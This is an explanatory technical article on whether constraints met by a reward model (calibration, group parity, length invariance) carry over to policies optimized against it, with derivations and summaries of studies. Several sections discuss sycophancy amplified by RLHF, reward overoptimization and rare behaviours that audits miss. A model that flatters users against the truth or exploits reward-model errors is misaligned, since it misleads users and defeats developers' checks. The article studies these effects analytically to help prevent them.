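# Do constraints satisfied by a reward model survive policy optimization against it?

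## Reward models, optimized policies and what it means for a constraint to survive

A reward model is a learned function that takes a prompt x and a response y and returns a number, r(x, y), meant to estimate how good the response is. Developers usually fit it to human judgments about which of two responses is better, then use it to train a language model. The language model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and training raises the probability of responses that scored well. The language model is called a policy when it is viewed as a probability distribution over responses to each prompt. The language model before this training is the reference policy, and the one after it is the optimized policy. The true reward is the quantity the reward model is supposed to estimate, such as correctness or what people would prefer on reflection.

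Developers often want more from a reward model than accuracy. They may also want its scores to match real preference rates, treat groups of people equally, or ignore features such as length. Suppose a reward model passes a test for length bias on a fixed set of prompts and responses, and developers then begin training a language model against it. Because the test covered only the reward model, it is still an open question whether the language model that people will use also avoids length bias.

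In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small open model, against an open reward model and subtracted a penalty for every token so that longer responses would stop getting higher rewards. As they raised the penalty, the average response shrank from 204 tokens to 170. But the model's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, while its accuracy on free-form factual questions fell from 0.56 to 0.41. In runs without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed where they had been before training, so the penalty caused both changes, which a check on length alone would have missed.

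In fairness research, it is just as easy to test something other than what is deployed. In *Fairness Aware Reward Optimization*, Choi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2026) build reward models under explicit group-fairness constraints and argue that the fairness transfers to the policy. Their experiments use the reward model to choose among multiple-choice answers or to pick one of ten sampled responses, without training a policy against its scores.

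### Fitting a reward model to comparisons

Annotators see a prompt with two responses and mark the better one. The Bradley–Terry model, a standard statistical model of paired comparisons, connects those choices to scores:

P(y beats y′) = σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)).

A score gap of 0 means a 50% chance that people prefer y, a gap of 1 means 73%, and a gap of 2 means 88%. Fitting adjusts the reward model to make the recorded choices likely by minimizing the average of −log σ(r(x, preferred) − r(x, rejected)). The loss on a pair is 0.13 when the preferred response scores 2 points higher than the rejected one and 2.13 when it scores 2 points lower.

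This loss depends only on differences between scores for the same prompt. Adding any number b(x) to every score on a prompt x leaves the loss unchanged, so comparisons can determine r only up to a constant per prompt, however much data there is. If an answer about cooking scores 3.1 and an answer about taxes scores 1.2, we therefore can't tell from the scores which answer is better. This rules out some constraints that sound sensible, such as requiring the average score on women's prompts to equal the average score on men's prompts, because the comparisons don't determine those averages. A constraint on differences between scores for the same prompt, or on the probabilities computed from them, doesn't have this problem.

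### The optimum of the training objective

The usual objective rewards high scores and charges for moving away from the reference policy. For each prompt, training looks for the policy π that maximizes

(average of r(x, y) when y comes from π) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

KL divergence is the average, over responses drawn from π, of log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)). It is measured in nats and equals zero only if nothing has changed. The weight β sets the price of change, so a small β means strong optimization. (Some papers use β for the inverse; the convention here is the same throughout.)

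This problem has an exact solution, and the derivation in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) takes only a few steps. Put both terms under one average, of r(x, y) − β log(π/π_ref). Divide by −β, which turns the maximization into minimizing the average of log(π/π_ref) − r/β. Since r/β is the logarithm of exp(r/β), the two pieces merge into log[π / (π_ref · exp(r/β))]. The denominator is not yet a probability distribution, because it need not sum to 1. Call its sum over all responses Z(x), and define

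π_opt(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x).

The quantity to minimize is now KL(π ‖ π_opt) − log Z(x). The second term does not depend on π. By Gibbs' inequality, the first term is at least zero, and equals zero only when π = π_opt. So the best policy is π_opt.

Optimization thus multiplies the probability of each response by its density ratio, exp(r(x, y)/β)/Z(x). A response that the reference policy never gives keeps a probability of zero. A constant b(x) added to every score on a prompt cancels in this ratio, so the policy does not depend on that constant, which the data left undetermined. The scale of the scores does affect the policy, since doubling every score has the same effect as halving β. As Lamparth and colleagues point out, two reward models that rank every pair of responses identically can therefore lead to different policies.

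With only two possible answers, A and B, everything fits on one line. Divide the formula for A by the formula for B, and Z(x) cancels:

log-odds of A after = log-odds of A before + (r(A) − r(B))/β.

Suppose the reference policy answers a prompt with A 30% of the time and B otherwise, and A scores 1 point higher than B. The log-odds of A start at −0.85. With β = 1 they rise to 0.15, which puts A at 54%. With β = 0.5 they rise to 1.15, or 76%. With β = 0.1 they reach 9.15, and A appears 99.99% of the time. The reward model's estimate of human opinion is the same for every β, because a 1-point gap always means that 73% of people prefer A. The optimized policy can match that 73% by coincidence, but it reproduces the reward model's percentages for gaps of every size only if β = 1 and the reference policy was split evenly.

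Dividing by β also means that a constraint must hold more exactly when β is small. Suppose a reward model should ignore padding but gives padded answers a bonus of 0.05. In a comparison test, this raises the predicted preference for the padded answer from 50% to 51.2%, which most audits would pass. At β = 0.02, the same bonus adds 2.5 to the log-odds of padding, so a policy that initially padded half its answers ends up padding 92% of them.

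### Best-of-n

A reward model can also steer a language model with no training at all. In best-of-n, the developer draws n responses from the reference policy and keeps the one with the highest score. To find the resulting distribution, give each response its reward quantile U, the probability that a fresh draw from the reference policy scores no higher. When scores are all distinct and no single response has much probability, U is spread evenly between 0 and 1. The best of n draws has a quantile below u only if all n do, which happens with probability uⁿ. The rate of change of uⁿ is n·u^(n−1), so the density ratio of a response is

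n · U^(n−1).

In best-of-n sampling with n = 10, a response at the very top of the reward ranking becomes ten times as likely as it was under the reference policy. One at the 90th percentile becomes 3.9 times as likely, and the median response becomes about one-fiftieth as likely. No response can become more than n times as likely. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) prove in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the KL divergence from the reference policy is at most log n − (n−1)/n, which is 1.4 nats for n = 10. Earlier work had treated this upper bound as the exact value.

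It fails as an equality when single responses carry a lot of probability, and the density ratio also needs a correction there. On the two-answer prompt above, with A at 30% and n = 4, the uncorrected ratio for A would be 4, which would make its new probability 120%. Beirami and colleagues give the exact new probability of a response as the chance that all n draws score no higher than it, minus the chance that all n score strictly lower. For A this is 1 − 0.7⁴, or 76%.

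That 76% matches the KL-regularized optimum at β = 0.5 only because the gap is 1 point. If the gap shrinks to 0.01, best-of-4 still yields 76%, because it uses only the order of the scores, while the KL-regularized optimum raises the rate only from 30.0% to 30.4%. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (Balasundaram and Rameshwar, 2026) shows that, for a single-step response with distinct rewards, the two methods agree if and only if the score equals a constant plus β(n−1)·log U, where U is the score's quantile. It also proves that the methods converge, per token, for very long responses if the tokens follow a Markov chain and the reward is a sum of local terms. There is no particular reason to expect an actual reward model's scores to take either form. A constraint on the size of score gaps, especially calibration, can therefore matter a great deal for the KL-regularized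 optimum and not at all for best-of-n.

### Three constraints, and the distributions they refer to

A reward model is *calibrated* if its predicted probabilities match the rates at which people choose each response. For example, if a model is calibrated, people choose the first response in 80% of the pairs where the model gives it an 80% chance of winning (a score gap of about 1.39 points). Expected calibration error is the average gap between predicted probability and observed rate across bins of scores.

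*Group parity* means that a chosen statistic is equal across groups of people. One of the statistics Choi and colleagues use is the average probability that the reward model assigns to the response annotators preferred. If that average is 0.74 for both prompts associated with women and prompts associated with men, parity holds for this statistic.

*Invariance* means that a score does not change when an irrelevant feature changes. For example, a reward model that is invariant to padding gives an answer the same score with or without an extra sentence repeating its conclusion. When the irrelevant feature is in the prompt, such as the name of the person asking, invariance has to be defined on the difference between the scores of two responses to the same prompt, because the scores for each prompt include an arbitrary constant that can differ between prompts.

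Invariance in this strict sense covers every input, so it still holds wherever optimization moves the policy. If r(x, y) = r(x, y′) for an answer and its padded version, the two get the same density ratio, so the optimized policy produces them in the same proportion as the reference policy for every β. Invariance does not make the policy more concise, because if the reference policy produced the padded version twice as often, the optimized policy does too.

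Calibration and group parity are averages over a collection of prompts and responses, as is the weak form of invariance that people usually test, a near-zero correlation between score and length. An average can be right even when the values that go into it are wrong. Choi and colleagues describe their parity condition as making the preference probability independent of the group, but equal averages are a weaker condition. A group where every pair has a preference probability of 0.74 has the same average as a group where half the pairs have 0.98 and half have 0.50.

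The audit distribution is the fixed set of prompts and responses used to test the reward model. The policy-induced distribution pairs those prompts with the optimized policy's responses. Optimization changes the mixture of responses, so an average over them can change even though the reward model has not. Lamparth and colleagues make this point about a reward model's dependence on length. The coefficient they compute depends on the reward model, the list of features and the distribution, so a correction that sets it to zero on the audit distribution generally leaves it nonzero on the policy-induced one.

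Calibration is a simple example. Suppose the audit contains many pairs with a 1-point reward gap. In half of them, the higher-scoring response is assertive in tone, and people prefer it 60% of the time. In the other half, it is plain, and people prefer it 86% of the time. The pooled rate is 73%, which matches what the reward model predicts for a 1-point gap, so the model passes. If nine in ten of the higher-scoring responses are assertive after optimization, the rate at the same gap drops to about 63%, but the reward model still predicts 73%.

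Developers' trust in calibrated scores was conditional in this way from early on. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) bases its case for using the scores as a training signal on their calibration, "at least on-distribution with the training set", and on the trained model's scores staying within the range that the calibration study covered. Optimization makes both conditions harder to meet because it searches for responses that score higher than usual.

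### Three meanings of "survive"

Whether a constraint survives optimization can be a question about the reward model, the policy, or a change. The answers can differ, so it helps to give each question its own name.

*Reward-side survival* means that the reward model still satisfies the constraint on responses from the optimized policy. In the example with the assertive answers, calibration does not survive in this sense.

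*Policy-side survival* means that the policy itself has the matching property. For group parity, that might mean answering correctly equally often for both groups. For calibration, it might mean that the policy is right 80% of the time when it expresses 80% confidence. The policy's confidence is distinct from the reward model's score, and in general either can be calibrated without the other.

*Relative survival* depends on whether the optimized policy violates the constraint more or less than the reference policy does. An optimized policy can fall short of parity and still be closer to it than the reference policy.

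A case with two groups pulls these apart. Every prompt has a good answer and a bad one, and the reward model scores the good answer exactly 1 point higher on every prompt from either group. Its treatment of the groups could hardly be more equal. The reference policy, however, gives the good answer 10% of the time to group 1 and 2% of the time to group 2, perhaps because its training text covered group 2's questions poorly. The log-odds rule then gives:

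| β | Good answers, group 1 | Good answers, group 2 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| reference policy | 10.0% | 2.0% | 8.0 points |
| 1 | 23.2% | 5.3% | 17.9 points |
| 0.5 | 45.1% | 13.1% | 32.0 points |
| 0.2 | 94.3% | 75.2% | 19.1 points |
| 0.1 | 100.0% | 99.8% | 0.2 points |

Reward-side survival holds fully in every row, since the gap is 1 point whatever the policy does. Policy-side survival fails by a wide margin at β = 0.5 and only slightly at β = 0.1. Relative survival depends on the strength of optimization. Moderate optimization multiplies the disparity by four, while strong optimization nearly removes it because the good answer scores higher for both groups. If the reward model had ranked the bad answer higher for group 2, strong optimization would have driven the groups apart.

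Published guarantees may use another comparison. The transfer theorem of Choi and colleagues compares the policy trained on a fair reward model with one trained on an unconstrained reward model. Even when such a bound holds, it doesn't establish whether either policy is fair, or fairer than the reference policy.

The relevant meaning of survival depends on who is asking. Users interact with the policy, so they need to know whether the policy itself satisfies the constraint. Someone who wants to know whether training did damage needs to compare the policy with the reference policy. Reward-side survival matters most to a developer who plans to keep using the reward model's scores, either for more training or to monitor the trained model.

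### Real training only approximates the formula

The expression π_ref · exp(r/β)/Z describes a fully optimized policy that can take any shape. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) use it as an idealization in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*. PPO (proximal policy optimization), long a standard training algorithm, approximates it when training runs close to convergence and the network is flexible enough. Best-of-n differs because its reweighting follows directly from the sampling procedure.

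GRPO (group relative policy optimization) departs from the formula in a more basic way. It samples a group of responses to each prompt, subtracts the group's average score from each score, and divides by the group's standard deviation. Vojnovic and Yun (2025), in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?*, derived the policies at which this procedure stops changing the policy, ignoring the clipping of large updates. The density ratio at those policies is not an exponential of the score but has the form 1/(1 − a/β), where a is the response's average normalized advantage over the policy's other responses. On a two-answer prompt, the normalization removes the size of the gap between the scores and leaves only their order. With groups of two and β = 0.04, a default they quote from a popular training library, an answer that starts at 30% probability ends at 97%, whether its score is higher by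 1 point or by 0.01. For a lead of 0.01, the exponential formula with the same β gives 35%. β weights a somewhat different penalty in each method, so the numbers are not strictly comparable, but no choice of β makes GRPO's result depend on the size of the gap. A slight length bias that is harmless under the exponential formula could therefore change a GRPO policy as much as a real difference in quality.

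The training code can also introduce a bias that the reward does not contain. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, noticed that GRPO divides each response's contribution to the loss by its length. A wrong answer of 1,000 tokens is then penalized a tenth as much per token as a wrong answer of 100 tokens, so the policy drifts toward long wrong answers even when the reward checks only correctness. They found that several popular implementations of PPO also divide by length. GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of each question's rewards, which gives more weight to questions that the model nearly always gets right or nearly always gets wrong. If one group's questions are harder than another's, equal scores can then change the policy by different amounts.

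The size of the length effect is disputed. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) reports that incorrect responses tended to be longer than correct ones when a small Qwen model was trained with GRPO's averaging. This fits the account of Liu and colleagues, although hard questions might produce long wrong answers anyway. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) reports that the effect is minor in GRPO, where right and wrong samples roughly balance within a step, and more pronounced in GSPO, a variant that uses the probability of whole responses. Either way, even if a reward model is perfectly invariant to length, the length of the policy's responses can shift for reasons that no test of the reward model would reveal.

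Experiments on ordinary accuracy support this. Scores on *RewardBench 2* (2025), a benchmark that checks whether reward models rank responses correctly, are a good predictor of how well a reward model does in best-of-n, roughly as one would expect of a method that uses only rankings. For training with PPO, high accuracy was necessary but not sufficient, and the details of the training setup also mattered. *R-Align* (2026) compared two language models with similar accuracy on standard benchmarks, using each as the reward model to train the same 8-billion-parameter policy under the same setup. The reward rose steadily in both runs, but one policy kept improving on tests of science, code and instruction-following while the other collapsed. The collapse is a case of overoptimization, in which the score keeps rising while the true reward falls.

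## The rule for how optimization changes the frequency of any behaviour

The formula for the optimized policy applies to one response at a time, but most constraints concern a property that many responses share. For example, a response is sycophantic if it agrees with a false belief that the user has stated or hinted at, and countless responses do this. Whether training makes sycophancy more common depends on the combined effect of the density ratio on all of them. Shapira and colleagues derived this effect, and their result holds for any behaviour with a bounded numerical measure.

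### The covariance rule

Let g(x, y) be a number that records the behaviour. It could be 1 for responses that agree with the user and 0 for all others, or 1 for correct answers to questions from one group of people. For each prompt,

(average of g under the optimized policy) − (average of g under the reference policy) = Cov(g, exp(r/β)) / Z.

Z is the average of exp(r/β), and the covariance of two quantities is the average of their product minus the product of their averages. All these averages are taken under the reference policy.

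The proof uses the density ratio w = exp(r/β)/Z, the factor by which optimization multiplies the probability of each response. The new average of g is therefore the reference policy's average of g·w. The average of w under the reference policy is 1 because the new probabilities sum to 1. The old average of g therefore equals (average of g)·(average of w), and subtracting it from the average of g·w leaves Cov(g, w). Z is constant for each prompt, so moving it outside the covariance gives the rule.

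Everything on the right-hand side depends only on the reference policy and the reward model, so a developer can in principle estimate the change before any training by sampling responses from the reference policy and scoring them. The behaviour can spread even if the reward model doesn't detect it, as long as responses with the behaviour tend to have something else that scores well.

For a yes/no behaviour the rule becomes a comparison of two averages. Let p be the share of the reference policy's responses that show the behaviour, m₁ the average of exp(r/β) among those responses, and m₀ the same average among the others. Then

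change in share = p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀)/Z.

Optimization multiplies the odds of the behaviour by m₁/m₀, so the behaviour becomes more common exactly when m₁ is larger than m₀. The same ratio determines the size of the penalty that would cancel the change. When each class contains only one response, the rule reduces to the log-odds rule for two answers.

When optimization is weak, β is large and exp(r/β) is close to 1 + r/β. The change in share is then about p(1 − p)/β times the gap in mean reward between the two classes. For example, if half of the responses agree with the user, those responses score 0.2 higher on average, and β = 10, the share that agree rises from 50% to about 50.5%. The direction of change then depends only on which class has the higher mean reward, and mean rewards are far easier to estimate than averages of exponentials.

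### Equal averages control only the first step

Making the reward model score responses with and without a behaviour equally on average keeps the behaviour's frequency steady at the very start of optimization, but can fail badly later.

Suppose that a policy gives two types of response equally often, and that the rewards of both types follow a Gaussian distribution with mean 0. The standard deviation is 1 for the first type and 0.5 for the second. The average of exp(r/β) for a type with standard deviation s is exp(s²/(2β²)), so optimization multiplies the odds of the first type by exp((1 − 0.25)/(2β²)), or exp(0.375/β²). This raises its share from 50% to 59% at β = 1, 82% at β = 0.5 and 99.8% at β = 0.25. The first type gains share despite having the same mean reward because it supplies most of the highest-scoring responses, and strong optimization selects those.

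A lemma in the proofs of Shapira and colleagues explains how this happens. As 1/β grows, the average of g changes at a rate equal to Cov(g, r) under the policy reached so far. When the two types have equal mean rewards under the reference policy, this covariance is zero there, so the rate starts at zero. But optimization also shifts each type towards its own best-scoring responses. By β = 1, the mean reward is 1 for the first type and 0.25 for the second, and this gap raises the first type's share further. Developers could catch the problem by measuring the means again on responses from the partly trained policy, but the original audit would not reveal it. Requiring zero correlation between score and length has the same weakness, because it also constrains r rather than exp(r/β).

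The direction of change can reverse. Shapira and colleagues construct a case in which one class of responses always scores 1, while the other usually scores 0 and occasionally scores much higher. Suppose agreeing and correcting responses are equally common, all agreeing responses score 1, and 99% of correcting responses score 0 while the remaining 1% score 3. The mean reward is 1 for agreement and 0.03 for correction, so the means alone suggest that optimization will increase agreement.

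| β | Share of agreeing responses |
|---|---|
| reference policy | 50.0% |
| 10 | 52.4% |
| 1 | 69.5% |
| 0.5 | 59.5% |
| 0.4 | 39.0% |
| 0.25 | 3.2% |

The best corrections are a hundred times rarer than corrections as a whole, but they score two points higher than any agreeing response, so optimization multiplies their frequency relative to agreeing responses by exp(2/β). This factor exceeds 100 when β is below about 0.43, close to where agreement falls below half.

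The reversal is beneficial in this version. If the labels are swapped, correcting false beliefs scores higher on average and mild optimization makes the policy more truthful, but strong optimization makes it agree with false beliefs 97% of the time. Finding this problem in advance would require a sample that includes the rare high-scoring agreeing responses, and a sample of 64 agreeing responses has a 53% chance of containing none of them.

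### The best-of-n version

The proof carries over to best-of-n with only the density ratio changed. Under best-of-n the ratio is n·U^(n−1), where U is the response's reward quantile, so

change in the average of g = n · Cov(g, U^(n−1)),

provided that ties for the highest score don't occur.

With n = 2 and a yes/no behaviour, the expression simplifies to p(1 − p)(2W − 1), where W is the probability that a random response with the behaviour outscores a random response without it. For a given p, the effect of best-of-2 therefore depends only on W. In the Gaussian example, each type outscores the other half the time, so best-of-2 leaves the shares at 50%. The type with the higher spread starts to gain at n = 3, where its share rises to 54%. It reaches 75% at n = 10 and 99% at n = 100.

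In the tail example, agreement also rises and then falls under best-of-n. It reaches 96% of selected responses at n = 7, because most sets of seven contain an agreeing response and no correction that scores 3. It then falls to 61% at n = 100 and 8% at n = 500, because larger sets are more likely to contain one of those corrections.

### From annotators' choices to response odds

A gap in mean reward between agreeing and correcting responses can come directly from the annotators who compare them. Shapira and colleagues prove that if annotators' choices follow the Bradley–Terry model and the reward model fits those choices perfectly, the gap equals the log-odds that an annotator chooses the agreeing response, averaged over pairs of one agreeing and one correcting response.

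A behaviour can win most comparisons and still have negative average log-odds of winning. Suppose that 90% of agreeing responses beat any correction 60% of the time, while the other 10% are so fawning that they win only 1% of the time. Annotators then choose agreement in 54% of comparisons, but the average log-odds are −0.09, so the mean-gap condition predicts that agreement will decline. If agreement starts at 50%, this prediction is barely right at β = 20, where the share is 49.9%, and wrong at β = 1, where it is 57%. Best-of-2 raises the share to 70%, because nine in ten agreeing responses outscore every correction. The fawning responses pull the average down a lot, but they hardly affect the outcome once optimization has made them rare.

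Even a slight bias in people's choices can have a large effect on the policy. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, consider annotators who start to favour a certain style of response, such as immediate emotional validation, because they work under sustained stress. If stressed annotators make 20% of the comparisons, and stress raises their preference for that style by 15 percentage points, the overall preference rises by 3 points, from 50% to 53% for a pair that would otherwise split evenly. A reward model that fits this exactly gives the favoured response an extra reward of log(0.53/0.47), or about 0.12.

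Optimization then multiplies the odds of the favoured response by exp(0.12/β), compared with a policy trained on unbiased scores. This factor is 1.13 at β = 1 and 3.3 at β = 0.1. With the larger factor, two responses that would have been equally likely appear 77% and 23% of the time. If every response in the favoured style gets the same bonus, the odds of the whole style change by the same factor, because a constant bonus multiplies m₁ by exp(bonus/β).

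Collecting more comparisons doesn't remove a bias of this kind, because the errors don't average out. Shared working conditions also make the bias harder to measure. In one calculation by Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 1,000 annotators in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 within each group, provide as much information as about 48 independent annotators. They chose these values for illustration, and nobody has measured the size of the effect in a real training pipeline.

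### Testing the rule on sycophancy

Shapira and colleagues looked for reward gaps using an existing set of sycophancy prompts built from factual question sets such as TriviaQA and TruthfulQA. In some prompts, the user suggests an answer but admits to being unsure. In others, the user challenges the model's earlier answer and asks "Are you sure?" For each prompt, they generated 64 responses under an instruction to support the user's position and 64 under an instruction to correct it. They scored all 128 with public reward models of about 0.4 to 7 billion parameters, trained on human comparisons.

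Agreeing responses had the higher mean score on roughly 30–40% of prompts. The larger reward models did no better than the smaller ones, and the share was slightly higher for challenges than for suggestions. These figures may overstate how much the reward models favour agreement itself. The instruction to be supportive could also have made responses more assertive or encouraging, and the study did not control for length or sentiment. Some prompts also contain no error to correct, such as one in which the user asks about a favourite colour and suggests blue.

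The researchers next tested whether these gaps predict behaviour. They split the prompts by the sign of the mean gap and applied best-of-n to a different language model, which was not told to agree or disagree. Sycophancy increased with n on prompts where agreement had scored higher and decreased with n on the rest, which were the majority. On that majority, selection made the model more willing to correct the user. The rule that amplifies a bias in the scores therefore also amplifies a tendency to reward the truth.

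The best-of-n rule is a theorem and didn't need experimental confirmation, but the experiment showed that a crude measurement was enough to predict the direction of change. The gap was measured on responses that other models had been instructed to write, and it used only the mean score, with no information about the tails. It still predicted the direction for natural responses from a new model. This may not hold at larger n or for other reward models, and the score distributions plotted in the study for three random prompts differ in skew.

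The study also compared the same starting model with a version trained by PPO, which was more sycophantic over the full set of prompts. This is weaker evidence for the rule, because it is unclear from the study whether that version was trained with any of the reward models it scored. Sycophancy could rise over the full set even if correction scored higher on most prompts, because the total depends on the size of each change as well as the number of prompts on which sycophancy rises or falls.

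### When training does not reach the exact optimum

The covariance rule assumes that the reward model stays fixed and that training finds the exact optimum separately for every prompt. If developers retrain the reward model partway through, they have to reapply the rule starting from the current policy and the new scores. The second assumption is harder to satisfy, because a neural network uses the same parameters for every prompt, so training on one prompt affects its answers to others.

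*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (Soubki, Tan and Cranmer, 2026) shows that part of the rule holds even when training doesn't reach the exact optimum. Let ω be the factor by which a training step multiplies the probability of a response. Whatever the training algorithm, the step changes the average of g by Cov(g, ω), computed under the policy before the step. This is the Price equation for the special case where each individual's trait stays fixed. George Price introduced the equation in 1970 to describe how natural selection changes the average of a trait. The proof is the one above with ω in place of w. Unlike the rule for the exact optimum, however, this equation doesn't relate ω to the reward.

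An experiment tested this by training Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a small language model, on multiple-choice arithmetic with a simplified form of GRPO. Each prompt included a hint, such as a user's guess, and the reward depended only on whether the answer was correct. The experiment varied how often the hints were right and used three random seeds for each setting. The sycophancy test used questions with wrong hints and measured whether the model's answers changed when the hint did.

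When hints were right at most 25% of the time in training, the hint had almost no effect on the final model. When they were right 50% of the time, one of the three runs ended with a model that followed nearly every wrong hint. At both 75% and 90%, two of the three runs did. This makes sense because a random guess among four options is right 25% of the time, so copying the hint beats guessing only if the hint is right more often than that.

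The exact-optimum version of the rule predicts the wrong direction of change in those runs. On a prompt with a wrong hint, every response that copies the hint scores 0 and some other responses score 1, so m₁ is smaller than m₀ and copying should become less common at every β. Instead, it became nearly universal, probably because copying was rewarded on prompts with correct hints and the model generalized it to the others. A reward can therefore be accurate on every prompt and still produce a sycophantic policy.

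The sum of the estimated covariances from each step matched the measured change in sycophancy to within 0.016, averaged over the seeds in each setting. But the calculation requires the policy from after each step, so it can account for a change only once it has happened. Different seeds in the same setting also ended at opposite extremes, so the setting alone did not determine the result.

Theory and practice also differ when rewards are random. If the reward is a coin flip independent of the response, its covariance with every behaviour is zero and the exact optimum is the reference policy. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, found that GRPO training on coin flips nonetheless made policies' responses less varied. They attribute this mainly to clipping, a standard limit on how much one update can gain from changing a token's probability. The usual covariance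 formula for a policy's variety leaves out clipping.

*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of noisy rewards, cites an experiment in which random rewards raised the score of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on a mathematics benchmark by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Some researchers think clipping caused the gain by strengthening habits the model already had, while others think the model had already seen the benchmark (contamination). Chen and colleagues argue that clipping provides no useful learning signal and that contamination can't fully explain the gains, since they also saw gains in other model families. For constraints, the loss of variety may be more worrying than the effect on accuracy. If a policy already agrees with users most of the time, training that concentrates probability on its most common responses could make it agree more often, even with an unbiased reward.

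### Behaviours that the reference policy almost never shows

If the reference policy never shows a behaviour, p is zero and the rule gives no change. If the behaviour is merely rare, the factor p(1 − p) is tiny, and Shapira and colleagues conclude that a reference policy with confident knowledge of its own is effectively safe from amplification. That is true only while optimization is moderate. Shu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Sampled Boltzmann Projection for KL-Regularized RLVR*, give the exact share for a reward of 1 or 0. If responses with the behaviour score 1 and all others score 0, the new share is

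p·a / (1 + p(a − 1)), where a = exp(1/β).

A behaviour that starts in 0.1% of responses rises to 0.3% at β = 1 and 96% at β = 0.1. Best-of-n makes no response more than n times as likely, so with n = 10 the behaviour reaches at most 1%.

Whether training reaches 96% depends on sampling, because training can reinforce only responses that are sampled. Shu and colleagues give the probability that N samples from the reference policy all miss the behaviour as (1 − p)^N. With p = 0.001 and 8 samples, this is 99.2%, and it takes about 3,000 samples on the same prompt to have a 95% chance of seeing the behaviour at least once. They study training on a fixed set of samples, where further passes over the data can't add a missing response. *MInTRL* (2026) describes a similar limit when the policy generates new responses during training. With a finite number of samples, training proceeds as if there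 were no reward for responses too rare to appear. This can protect against exploitable errors in the reward, because a policy too weak to produce an exploit can't learn to use it (*Checking the Checkers*).

That protection is weaker across a whole training run than on a single prompt. With 100,000 prompts and 8 responses to each, a behaviour that occurs in one response in a thousand appears about 800 times. If what the model learns from those cases carries over to other prompts, as it did with the arithmetic hints, the behaviour becomes more common in later samples. An audit of 300 responses from the reference policy would have had a 74% chance of finding no instances.

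## How far a guarantee reaches as the policy moves away from the reference

Suppose an audit finds that a language model reveals private information in 0.1% of its responses before any training against a reward model. A developer who doesn't know how the reward model scores those responses can't use the covariance rule to find the rate after optimization, but can still calculate an upper limit, which is 0.1% multiplied by the largest density ratio of the optimized policy to the original.

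### Worst cases for a rare violation

In best-of-n sampling, the selected response can violate the constraint only if at least one of the n draws does. If each draw violates it with probability ε, the probability of at least one violation is 1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ, which is at most nε. A violation rate of 0.1% can therefore rise to at most about 6.2% at n = 64, and it gets that high only if the reward model ranks violations above all other responses.

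For the KL-regularized optimum, the limit depends on R, the difference between the highest and lowest scores that responses to the same prompt can get. In the density ratio exp(r/β)/Z, the numerator is at most exp(r_max/β) and Z is at least exp(r_min/β). No response can therefore become more than exp(R/β) times as likely, so

new rate ≤ ε · exp(R/β).

This bound weakens quickly as β falls. With R = 1, a rate of 0.1% can rise to 0.7% at β = 0.5 and to 15% at β = 0.2. At β = 0.1 the factor is about 22,000, which puts the bound far above 100% and makes it useless. R = 1 is also a narrow range. If a reward model is 99% sure that people prefer one response to another, their scores differ by 4.6 points. With R = 4.6, the bound for the same 0.1% rate passes 100% once β falls below about 0.67.

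Developers often monitor the KL divergence between the policy and the reference during training, and a low value limits how much the frequency of any behaviour can have changed. By Pinsker's inequality, which fairness guarantees also use, an event's probability can differ between two distributions by at most √(KL/2). At 0.02 nats, no behaviour can change in frequency by more than 10 percentage points. At 2 nats or more, the inequality rules out no change, because the limit is at least 100 points.

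Pinsker's inequality is loose for rare events, because it ignores how rare they are. The exact worst case is easy to find. The cheapest way to raise a violation rate from ε to q is to multiply the probability of every violation by one factor and the probability of everything else by another, which costs

q · log(q/ε) + (1 − q) · log((1 − q)/(1 − ε)) nats.

For a starting rate of 0.1%, this gives:

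| KL divergence | Limit from Pinsker's inequality | Highest rate possible |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 nats | 22.5% | 3.7% |
| 0.5 nats | 50.1% | 12.7% |
| 1 nat | 70.8% | 22.1% |
| 2 nats | 100% | 38.6% |

A KL divergence of 2 nats from the reference can raise the rate of violations from one response in a thousand to almost two in five. An ordinary reward model can cause this. It happens at the KL-regularized optimum if every violation gets a bonus of 6.4β, which is 0.64 points at β = 0.1, and all responses are otherwise scored alike. At the same divergence, the rate of a one-in-a-million violation can reach 18%.

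A limit on KL divergence allows this because KL averages the logarithm of the density ratio. A violation that has become 386 times as likely adds only log 386, or about 6, to that average. Best-of-64 can be up to 3.2 nats from the reference in KL divergence, and another policy at that distance could violate the rule in 56% of its responses. Best-of-64 stays below 6.2% because it caps the density ratio, which a limit on KL doesn't do.

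### Charging for the density ratio itself

A penalty that grows with the density ratio, and not just with its logarithm, protects rare events much better. The chi-squared divergence is half the average of (w − 1)² under the reference policy, where w is the density ratio. (Some definitions leave out the half.) By the covariance rule, the change in the violation rate is the covariance of w with a variable that is 1 for violations and 0 otherwise. A covariance can't exceed the product of the two standard deviations, so

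change in rate ≤ √(2χ² · ε(1 − ε)).

At a chi-squared divergence of 2, a violation rate of 0.1% can rise to at most 6.4%, and a one-in-a-million rate to at most 0.2%. The possible increase shrinks as the violation gets rarer, whereas Pinsker's inequality allows the same increase for every event. The jump from 0.1% to 38.6%, which took a KL divergence of 2 nats, has a chi-squared divergence of 74.

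*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) turns this into a training method. It starts from direct preference optimization (DPO), which skips the separate reward model and trains the policy on human comparisons as if β·log w were the reward, where w is the density ratio. The paper's method, χPO, replaces log w with w + log w, a one-line change that amounts to adding a chi-squared penalty to the KL penalty. At the optimum, the density ratio can grow only to about 1 + R/β, compared with exp(R/β) under KL alone. With R = 1 and β = 0.1, that is 11 instead of 22,000, so a violation rate that starts at 0.1% can rise only to about 1%.

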